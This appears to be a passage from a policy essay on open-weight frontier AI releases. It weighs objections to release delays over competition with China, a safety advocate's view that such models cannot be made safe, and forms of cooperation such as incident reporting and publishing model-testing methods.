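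Others object to losing time against China. Zuckerberg warns that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk, though he allows exceptions. An expiry date would limit the lost time but not eliminate it, and only verified Chinese participation would fully answer the objection.

Some safety advocates can't compromise either. If Mowshowitz is right that nothing can make open-weight frontier models safe, the Manhattan Institute's releases would be acceptable only while they stayed well behind the frontier. Advocates who want open weights to check the most powerful labs would then get the least help when those labs were furthest ahead.

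People who refuse all limits could still cooperate in ways that don't restrict anyone's releases. They could report incidents, publish methods for testing models and warn software developers about flaws. Closed labs could join them without needing an antitrust exemption, because they wouldn't be agreeing to a pause.
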